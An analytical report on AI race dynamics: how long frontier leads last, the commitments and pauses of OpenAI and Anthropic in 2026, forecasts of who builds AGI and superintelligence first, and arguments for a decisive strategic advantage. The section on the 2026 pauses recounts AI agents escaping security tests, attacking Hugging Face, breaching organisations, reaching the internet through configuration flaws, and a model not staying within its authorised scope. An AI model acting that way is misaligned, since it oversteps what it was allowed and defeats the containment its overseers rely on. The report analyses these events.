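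| Rival's new pace | What the rival gets | Leader's lead a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times the old pace | None of the gain | 15 months |
| 1.3 times | Some of it | 9 months |
| 1.7 times | A rented model that is a few months old | 4 months |
| 2 times | All of it | 1.5 months |

The lead shrinks in the bottom row because the rival speeds up on the same date as the leader, when its own technology is still less advanced. In the growth models, a follower speeds up only after reaching the level of ability at which the leader did, but renting the leader's AI removes that wait. The same doubling of pace could therefore extend the lead to more than a year or cut it in half, depending on what the leader sells.

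As progress accelerates, the leading developer may keep more of the productivity gain to itself, even if its delay before release stays the same. If it starts selling each model four months after first using it internally, its customers are about 5 points behind at the old pace of 15 points a year and about 10 points behind at 29 points a year. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% more productivity per point, the developer's researchers would be 1.5 times as productive as its customers' at the old pace and 2.3 times as productive at the faster one.

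Cost is less of an obstacle for a rich rival. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A competitor could buy the same amount for each of 500 researchers for $75 million a year. But the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, and OpenAI doesn't have to pay the prices it charges customers. A seller could also refuse to supply that much AI to a competitor.

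These figures leave out several important parts of the leader's advantage. The leader knows which methods work, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it considers this knowledge valuable to rivals. Benchmark scores for internal models also don't establish how useful those models are for research. A direct test would give comparable teams the same problems and computing power, with some using the internal model and the others using the best model on sale. None of the measurements above comes from such a test, and all of them describe systems that mostly assist people. If the leader kept an AGI in-house while its rivals could rent only weaker systems, the gap between its internal model and what it sells could be much wider than the gap between Mythos 5 and its successor.

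## What developers have promised and done about going further

An AGI workforce can help a developer build superintelligence only if the developer keeps using it. The first organisation to build AGI might instead pause until its safety work catches up, wait for an agreement with its rivals, or hand the job to a competitor it trusts. Developers have promised to do some of these things, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their best models.

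### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

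If OpenAI kept this promise, the first AGI developer would be more likely to reach superintelligence first too, because it would gain OpenAI's help and lose one of its strongest competitors. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

However, the conditions leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would judge whether the other project was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed. Two years is also a long time when leads are typically about three months. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic wasn't clearly going to build it first. The promise also covers only the approach to AGI, and it doesn't require OpenAI to stop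 if OpenAI is ahead.

It's unclear whether the Charter's promise still stands, and a competitor would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't repeat the promise when he published five new principles in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That arrangement wouldn't require any developer to stop competing. Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and in June OpenAI (2026) said they guide its work. But Altman didn't withdraw the Charter, and the clause was still on OpenAI's website in late June. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, yet the post doesn't mention this omission.

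Altman's principles also include putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, and Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that no one should have. If OpenAI built AGI first and sold it that widely, it would give up much of its advantage.

### What AGI meant for Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how their approach changed. A 2023 agreement, which The Information described a year later, tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. By that test,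 a system could match the median person at every cognitive task and still not count as AGI because it could not generate enough profit.

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a new procedure in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and dropped it six months later. The right-hand column combines Microsoft's summary of the amended agreement with The Irish Times' report, *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

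| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | The AGI clause is gone |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI is winding down transfers, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
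| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap, whatever OpenAI achieves |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | On any cloud, though products normally launch on Microsoft's first |

The change matters most for an AGI that OpenAI keeps to itself. In the 2025 agreement, confidential research included models intended only for internal use. OpenAI could therefore have hidden an AGI from the public, but to end Microsoft's rights to that research before 2030, it would have had to declare AGI and have the panel review the declaration. Now OpenAI can keep its research from Microsoft without declaring AGI. A declaration also no longer frees OpenAI from payments, so OpenAI has less reason to make one early.

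If OpenAI sells its AGI, Microsoft still has a licence until 2032. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity in exchange for certainty, and that its access was royalty-free. Microsoft's rights extended to model weights under the 2025 terms. If they still do, Microsoft could legally run OpenAI's released models in its own data centres. That would put it in a good position to follow OpenAI quickly, although it would lack whatever OpenAI had built since releasing those models.

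### Organisations that name superintelligence as their goal

Microsoft is now also a competitor. The October 2025 agreement let it pursue AGI alone or with others. However, any AGI it developed with OpenAI's intellectual property had to stay within limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. The following month, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft had its own frontier models by June 2026.

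Meta Superintelligence Labs has also built products, the Muse Spark models, while working towards superintelligence. Despite their names, the Meta and Microsoft teams are following much the same plan as OpenAI and Anthropic, releasing successively better models. Neither the Meta nor the Microsoft team has topped the Epoch index.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, has described a safe superintelligence as its "one goal and one product", and originally intended to release nothing else. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), SSI had no product and had given no public demonstration by July 2026. Nvidia invested in it that month after gaining rare access to its secret research, and agreed to supply chips that should increase its training capacity tenfold. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe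 superintelligence?*, puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion, up from $3 billion by late 2025.

SSI may be changing course. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI's first model might be close, but the company seems not to have released one by the end of November.

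Even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, its system would probably pass through the AGI level. Unless another developer had already built AGI, SSI would be first to both milestones, and the public might learn of both on the same day. Without selling an AGI first, SSI would have no income from customers. Its $8 billion can pay for a few years of research, but the company would probably need much more to win a long race by scaling.

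### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

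There is a reasonable argument for this change. If a careful developer pauses when a careless one is two weeks behind, the careless one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But each developer can make the same argument about the next, and in *Racing to the Precipice* close races are what make teams cut safety. The new rule also depends on Anthropic knowing how far ahead it is, which is hard when everyone is withholding models. The question may soon become practical. According to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #193*, Anthropic warned in the document it filed for its stock market listing that it "may imminently" reach its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

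OpenAI paused training in response to accidents rather than under a plan made in advance. In July a large group of its AI agents escaped from a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It announced this on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the same period.

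OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally for work with software tools. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network security and resumed on 1 October. However, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

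OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike a pause in training, this left OpenAI able to study the model and use what it learned for the next one. The company lost sales and a place in the public rankings, but not necessarily any progress towards superintelligence.

### What a pause costs a leader

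If a leader stops completely and its rival carries on, its lead shrinks by a day for each day of the pause. The table applies this to a follower three weeks behind and one three months behind. The last two columns show the progress the leader gives up on the Epoch index, first at the usual 14 points a year and then at the 29 points a year that METR found on Anthropic's version of the index.

| Length of pause | Follower 3 weeks behind | Follower 3 months behind | Points lost at 14 a year | Points lost at 29 a year |
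|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | Leader is 10 days ahead | Leader is 80 days ahead | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 weeks | Leader is 3 weeks behind | Leader is 7 weeks ahead | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | Leader is 23 weeks behind | Leader is 3 months behind | 7 | 14.5 |

An 11-day pause therefore matters very little unless the race is extremely close. A six-month pause, which may be nearer to what a hard safety problem needs, would erase any lead of the usual length. When progress is faster, the leader also gives up more capability by pausing for the same amount of time.

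Most real pauses are partial, so they can delay research by less than their length. During an 11-day halt in training, researchers can still plan experiments, analyse old results and fix bugs. But the more research AI does, the more a pause in using it slows a laboratory down. A pause that covers internal use as well as training, as the September one did, takes away a laboratory's most capable research agents. If AGIs were doing nearly all the research, stopping them would effectively stop the whole laboratory.

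OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The public record gives some idea of its size. Astra remained the top model on the Epoch index throughout the pause and for more than five weeks after training resumed. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then overtook it by 5 points. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 1 point of progress at the usual pace and 2 at the faster one. They therefore probably explain less than half of the gap. Shelving GPT-6.1 may explain more of it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. The new model matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, and was 3 points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index.

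So OpenAI held back and was roughly level with its main competitor two months later. This is some evidence that a leader can pause briefly without falling behind, but Anthropic had slowed down too. By the end of November it had also decided to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents. Models take months to get from pretraining to release, so that delay wouldn't affect the 2026 rankings.

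### Would rivals pause as well?

A leader that pauses keeps its lead if its rivals pause for just as long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this commitment, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". By November, OpenAI had evaluators whom Zvi calls "somewhat embedded".

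Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less enthusiastic. In ETV Bharat's account, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had held back a Muse model on its own and implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. His example shows that a company can be careful without an agreement, but Meta was months behind, so its delay had little effect on who led. His approach is harder to rely on when the leader would lose first place by waiting, because the leader would have to accept that loss.

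The companies' attempts to cooperate have had mixed results. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies negotiated a deal to test each other's models and got as far as contracts before it collapsed. If two companies that both favour pacing can't agree on mutual testing, an agreement to stop training will be harder to reach, especially with companies that don't favour pacing.

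Even so, both went further in late November. Amodei proposed laws on the pace of frontier development. A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first, they would have to show that they can monitor what their models are doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked every frontier developer to commit to the same.

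The proposal is meant to solve the leader's problem. OpenAI complained that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards, and it wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can more easily slow down together when they can quickly see a rival speeding up. But Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

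It's also unclear whether developers can measure progress well enough. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. InfoCom reports that Pachocki admits the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. A developer could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while making its system much more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

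If developers adopted thresholds and kept to them, a later developer could overtake an earlier one even under the same rules. Suppose developer A reaches a threshold in January and needs eight months to show that it can monitor its model. Developer B reaches it in April but has better monitoring and needs only three months. B may proceed in July, two months before A. To keep its lead, the first AGI developer would need to be ahead in safety research as well as in capability, unless its rival published safety methods that it could use.

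A limit relative to human ability could also keep every participating developer from building a system that meets stricter definitions of superintelligence, such as the one Genewein and colleagues use. If anyone then built such a system, the first to do so would be a developer outside the agreement.

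## Forecasts and surveys of who will be first and how long the transition will take

Growth models, race models and the record of past leads each cover part of the question. A forecaster has to combine them and allow for pauses and takeovers. Several hundred people have forecast how long the transition from AGI to superintelligence will take, and about a hundred have forecast who will build AGI first, but hardly anyone seems to have forecast who will build superintelligence first.

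### Who will build the first AGI

Metaculus is a website where people give probabilities for future events and the site combines them into one forecast. In August 2025, the favourite in Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) was Alphabet, Google's parent company. Manifold, where people bet play money, had a different favourite in Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*:

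| | Metaculus, Aug 2025 | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, Apr 2025 | Manifold, Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 34.6% | 35.2% | 33.1% | 20% | 24% |
| OpenAI (with Microsoft on Manifold) | 21.2% | 21.5% | 21.6% | 31% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 17.7% | 26.4% | 16% | 12% |

The rules may explain part of the disagreement. On Manifold, the winner is the first organisation to reveal an AGI publicly, so a developer that kept its AGI in-house could lose to one that built AGI later but revealed it. The AGI must match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. If nobody has done that by 2030, the winner is whoever has made the most progress. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 is therefore betting on who will be ahead at the end of 2029. The Metaculus question, by contrast, stays open until the end of 2075.

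Manifold also treats OpenAI and Microsoft as one option, although they now compete. In a merger, it credits whichever partner leads the research. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers still led the work, Manifold would name Anthropic the winner, even though Meta would win under the convention of crediting whoever controls the model and the computers. Such an acquisition is plausible, since The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that bettors on Polymarket, a real-money site, gave Anthropic a 36% chance and OpenAI a 29% chance of being acquired within a couple of years.

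But rules can't fully explain this, because The Information found two other Manifold markets in which Google DeepMind was the favourite. Google DeepMind has rarely led Epoch AI's index, so people who favour Alphabet must be relying on something other than the rankings. Plausible reasons are Google's chips and advertising income, which would both help in a long race.

In other markets, people bet on who will *announce* AGI. According to The Information, Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing it in the following year. *Forecasting AGI* argues that such odds probably overstate the chance that OpenAI will actually have AGI, because it might make the announcement as marketing. In May 2026, a very small Manifold market, *AI Singularity (props)*, gave xAI and OpenAI the same 14% chance of announcing AGI before 2027. In the market on who will reveal AGI first, xAI's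 chance had been only about a third of OpenAI's. The odds can also depend heavily on a market's wording. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows a 73% chance of an announcement before 2031, but only an official and explicit claim counts, so Greg Brockman's remark that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI probably wouldn't qualify.

Forecasters agree more about what kind of organisation will be first. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would come from a government project. These are separate questions, and forecasters don't have to keep their answers consistent. In July 2025, the figures listed alongside Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) were 90% for a corporation, 11% for a government project and 8% for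 a non-profit, which add up to 109%. Some projects could belong to two of these groups, but that overlap is probably too small to explain the excess.

### From AGI odds to superintelligence odds

No significant forecast seems to name the first developer of superintelligence. The Manifold market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* comes fairly close, but it is about whether a single superintelligence will end up in control, not who will have built it.

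The AGI odds can still illustrate what such a forecast might look like. Suppose the first AGI developer, whoever it is, has a 70% chance of also building the first superintelligence, and that if it fails, its rivals' chances are proportional to their June 2026 AGI odds on Metaculus. Alphabet then has a 23% chance of being first to both (70% of 33.1%) and about an 8% chance of building the first superintelligence after a rival builds the first AGI, for a total of just under 32%. Anthropic's total is 26% and OpenAI's is 22%. All three totals are within two percentage points of the companies' AGI odds.

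The 70% is a guess, so the table also tries 95% and 40%. The last three columns show the odds if Anthropic turns out to be the first AGI developer:

| Chance that the first AGI developer stays first | Alphabet, before AGI | Anthropic, before AGI | OpenAI, before AGI | Anthropic, after it builds AGI | Alphabet, after Anthropic builds AGI | OpenAI, after Anthropic builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
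| 95% | 33% | 26% | 22% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| 70% | 32% | 26% | 22% | 70% | 13% | 9% |
| 40% | 30% | 26% | 22% | 40% | 27% | 18% |

A market on who will build the first superintelligence would be weak evidence of whether the first AGI developer would keep its lead. Two people could disagree completely about whether early leads last and still give almost the same odds today, and their disagreement would show only when somebody built AGI. A conditional question would be more useful, such as whether Anthropic will build the first superintelligence if it builds the first AGI.

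The odds barely move because of the assumption that rivals benefit in proportion to their AGI odds. If the whole 30% went instead to a government programme launched after the first AGI, the programme would be the favourite, and Alphabet would fall to 23%, Anthropic to 18% and OpenAI to 15%. Giving it the whole 30% is extreme, but a launch after the first AGI isn't absurd. In October 2026, Metaculus's median date for the launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI was February 2028, about five months after its median date for a weak form of AGI.

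### How long the transition will take

Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) asks for the time until the first superintelligent AI. The forecast has changed since casens, a user of the site, posted the question:

| Date | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12.1 months | 42.2 months | 141.6 months |
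| July 2025 | 320 | 8.2 months | 29.9 months | 120 months |
| October 2026 | 357 | 8.5 months | 28.1 months | 117 months |

The median fell by a year in the first eight months and has hardly moved since. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have fluctuated over the same period. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033, and by October it had moved to November 2030.

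The forecast's range matters more than its median. In October, half of the probability lay between eight and a half months and almost ten years, and in July 2025 the forecast gave a 12% chance that the transition would take more than 50 years. A smooth curve through the October quartiles (roughly lognormal, but wider above the median than below it) gives about a 10% chance that the transition takes less than three months, and about a one in three chance that it takes less than a year.

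The same curve can go into the overtaking condition from the growth models. The table shows the chance that the transition is long enough for a faster follower to win:

| Follower's speed relative to leader's | Leader 3 months ahead | Leader 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 47% | 23% |
| 1.25 times | 64% | 36% |
| 1.5 times | 74% | 45% |
| 2 times | 81% | 54% |

If the Metaculus forecast is about right and leads stay at about three months, a follower that is only 10% faster has almost an even chance of overtaking. But the table assumes that such a follower exists, and having AGI might make the leader the fastest developer. The forecast also covers the time until anyone builds superintelligence, so if a follower wins, the leader's transition would have taken longer than forecast.

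The starting point is also a problem, because Metaculus defines AGI in two ways. Its weak AGI is a single system that passes a fixed list of tests. The criteria that Matuschak quotes require the system to be unified enough to explain its own reasoning, which rules out a collection of separate programs that each pass one test. The stricter AGI must also have general robotic abilities. In October 2026 the median date for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the stricter AGI. The forecasts don't contradict each other, because medians don't add up exactly and different people answered each question. But if they are roughly right, anyone who measures the transition from the stricter AGI may find that superintelligence already exists.

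The forecast is shorter when the bar for superintelligence is lower. Metaculus also asks about a "superintelligent oracle", a system that answers questions. The median forecast for that question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), was 19 months in February 2025. By October it was 22 months, compared with 33 for the question that casens wrote.

Manifold has two markets on whether the transition will take six months or less, with different rules. Manifold users settle one through monthly polls that ask whether weak AGI exists but don't define it. A third of respondents already thought it did when the market opened, and the trend pointed to a consensus by February 2025. The other market, *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, relies on expert consensus. It also requires superintelligence to cause major social, political or environmental change within the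 six months, so a developer that reached superintelligence in three months but kept it in-house wouldn't count.

### A model and the people who built it

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, simulates the path from an "automated coder", which can do all of a developer's coding, to superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Much depends on "research taste", or skill in choosing which experiments to run. If each doubling of effective compute improves taste enough to more than offset ideas getting harder to find, progress keeps speeding up until it approaches physical limits. With Eli Lifland's parameters, this happens in 38% of the simulations. The median simulation takes five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence.

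However, Lifland's own median is two years and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's is 18 months, because both account for factors the model omits. A shorter transition gives a faster follower less time to catch up. If the transition takes the leader five years, a follower that is 25% faster can start almost a year late and still finish first, but if it takes 18 months, the follower has to start less than four months late. Citations of the AI Futures Project are therefore ambiguous unless they specify whether they mean the model's estimate or the forecasters' own.

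METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model as far too sensitive to one parameter, which sets whether the length of the tasks that AI can do grows faster than exponentially. Changing it can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has fewer parts and may well be more robust, but it doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it forecasts only when AI will automate research. It doesn't forecast how long superintelligence would take after that, which is the period in which a follower would have to overtake the leader.

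### What AI researchers expect

A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which 738 AI researchers answered at least in part, asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Machines could count as "vastly better" by being vastly more capable or just vastly cheaper. The survey also asked about a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, which is close to an intelligence explosion. The median estimates for that were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

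These answers imply a much slower transition than the Metaculus forecast does. The curve through the Metaculus quartiles gives about a 46% chance of superintelligence within two years, even though the forecast starts from a much weaker AI, which should make the transition longer. But the researchers answered before ChatGPT came out, and many might answer differently now.

Their answers also depend heavily on wording. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI* describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers put a 50% chance on AI being able to do any *task* by 2047, but any *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. If wording can move an answer by 69 years, a gap of ten percentage points between two surveys may not mean much.

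Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in November 2026, that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive much sooner, possibly as early as 2027. Metaculus's median date for weak AGI is September 2027, so superintelligence that year would require either AGI earlier than most forecasters expect or a transition of at most a few months.

### Would one company dominate?

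If the first AGI developer kept a large lead all the way to superintelligence, it might become far more powerful than any other company. Metaculus forecasters think such dominance is unlikely. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) stood at 3% in July 2025 and, with 78 forecasters, at 5% in June 2026. A related question by will_aldred, *5Y after AGI, AI company military power* (2024), also stood at 5% in June 2026.

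In October 2024, the forecasts for the dominance question on Metaculus had a median of 7% but a mean of 14%, so a few of the 32 forecasters must have thought dominance much more likely than the rest did.

A low chance of dominance doesn't mean that the first AGI developer will probably be overtaken. A company could be first to both AGI and superintelligence but never dominate, because its lead was only a few weeks each time or because a government took control of its systems. Forecasters may also expect AI to change the economy more slowly than its abilities would suggest. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, though only 35 people answered.

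The dominance question may also close before anyone knows the answer. It is one of 33 questions in Metaculus's experimental set *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which ends in January 2036. For five years to pass by then, AGI would have to arrive by January 2031. Metaculus's median date for the stricter definition of AGI is only two months before that, so on that definition the question has close to an even chance of closing too early.

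### How much weight the forecasts deserve

The question that matters most here, who will build AGI, had drawn only 98 forecasters by October 2026, compared with about 1,900 for the date of AGI. In the seven months in which Anthropic's forecast chance of being first rose by almost nine points, the number of forecasters grew from 61 to 78, so newcomers may account for part of the rise. The transition question closes in 2150 and Metaculus plans to resolve it in 2200, so forecasters won't live to see the answer and have little reason to be careful.

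Only short-range questions have produced results so far. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* (RyanBeck, 2024) stood at 1% in November 2025, with only weeks left to run, and resolved as no. Questions about which organisation will win are harder. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* concerned a contest that ended in November 2025. Forecasters gave OpenAI 29%, "another organization" 28% and Google 17%. The winner was none of the six companies listed, so the forecast wasn't far off. Still, anyone choosing between Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic could similarly overlook a winner outside those three.

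Opinion about who will lead also shifts quickly. In January 2026, forecasters answering Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* gave Google a 41% chance of topping a ranking based on users' votes that November. Google's chance had fallen 12 percentage points in a month, and OpenAI's had risen 11. If odds for a date ten months away can move that much in a month, odds for an event several years away should have wide margins of error.

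Forecasters' record on the speed of progress is better documented, and most have underestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a result in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took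 six to 18 months.

The errors were not all in the same direction, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd also covers only one period, when progress stayed on an unusually fast trend, so anyone who expected a slower trend was wrong on many questions at once.

AGI and superintelligence could both arrive earlier than Metaculus forecasters expect without the transition between them being any shorter. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2033, and they actually arrive in 2028 and 2031. Both forecasts were two years too late, but the forecaster was right that the transition would take three years, and the length of the transition determines how much time a follower has. The transition would be shorter than expected only if progress between AGI and superintelligence were faster than forecasters expect. It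 might be, since a feedback loop would have its largest effect there, but nobody can check that against a record that covers only the period before AGI.

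## What a fast transition would give the first developer

If the forecasters are wrong and the transition takes only a few months, the first AGI developer will probably build the first superintelligence too. It might then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let it dominate the world. With that advantage, it could force its rivals to stop working on AI. But rivals who see this coming have a strong reason to stop the leader before then, which could change who builds superintelligence first.

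### The argument for a decisive advantage

In this argument, one developer builds AGI slightly before anyone else and sets it to work on AI research. Progress becomes so fast that within months the developer has superintelligence, far more capable than anyone else's AI. It uses superintelligence to gain military or economic power that rivals can neither match nor effectively counter.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine" and contrast it with two others. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast progress but think humanity will lose control of the resulting AI. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance of power between states.

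Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for the dominance doctrine in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate whoever doesn't, so the United States must build it before China does. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept most of the argument, including that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, but they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close.

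It can be doubtful that the leader would gain a decisive advantage even if every step towards one is plausible. After AGI, the transition to superintelligence has to be fast, the leader's gap over others has to be large, the leader has to convert that gap into power, and nobody can respond effectively. If each of these had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, the leader would have only a 41% chance of a decisive advantage.

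### From a small lead to a large gap

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that there may be no level of AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage over rivals at every lower level. Supporters of racing often seem to assume that there is one. AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but not over a rival at level 29. In that case, a small lead is enough only if the leader's AI improves very quickly.

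To put numbers on this, suppose AGI is level 15, superintelligence is level 30, and every level takes equally long. The leader is three months ahead:

| Length of transition | Time per level | Leader's advantage when the follower reaches AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 days | 15 levels |
| 1 year | 24 days | almost 4 levels |
| 5 years | 4 months | less than 1 level |

If progress accelerated during the transition, the gap would be smaller at first and larger later. But in a five-year transition, a follower would still be only slightly behind for a long time.

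In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states. They think superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid or sudden leap in capabilities. If capabilities improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up, or see where the leader was heading and interfere. They think a leader is unlikely to pull away slowly, because gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

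Catching up may also be easier than staying ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than reaching it. They accept that AI systems might avoid this limit by inventing better algorithms, provided those improvements don't soon diminish too.

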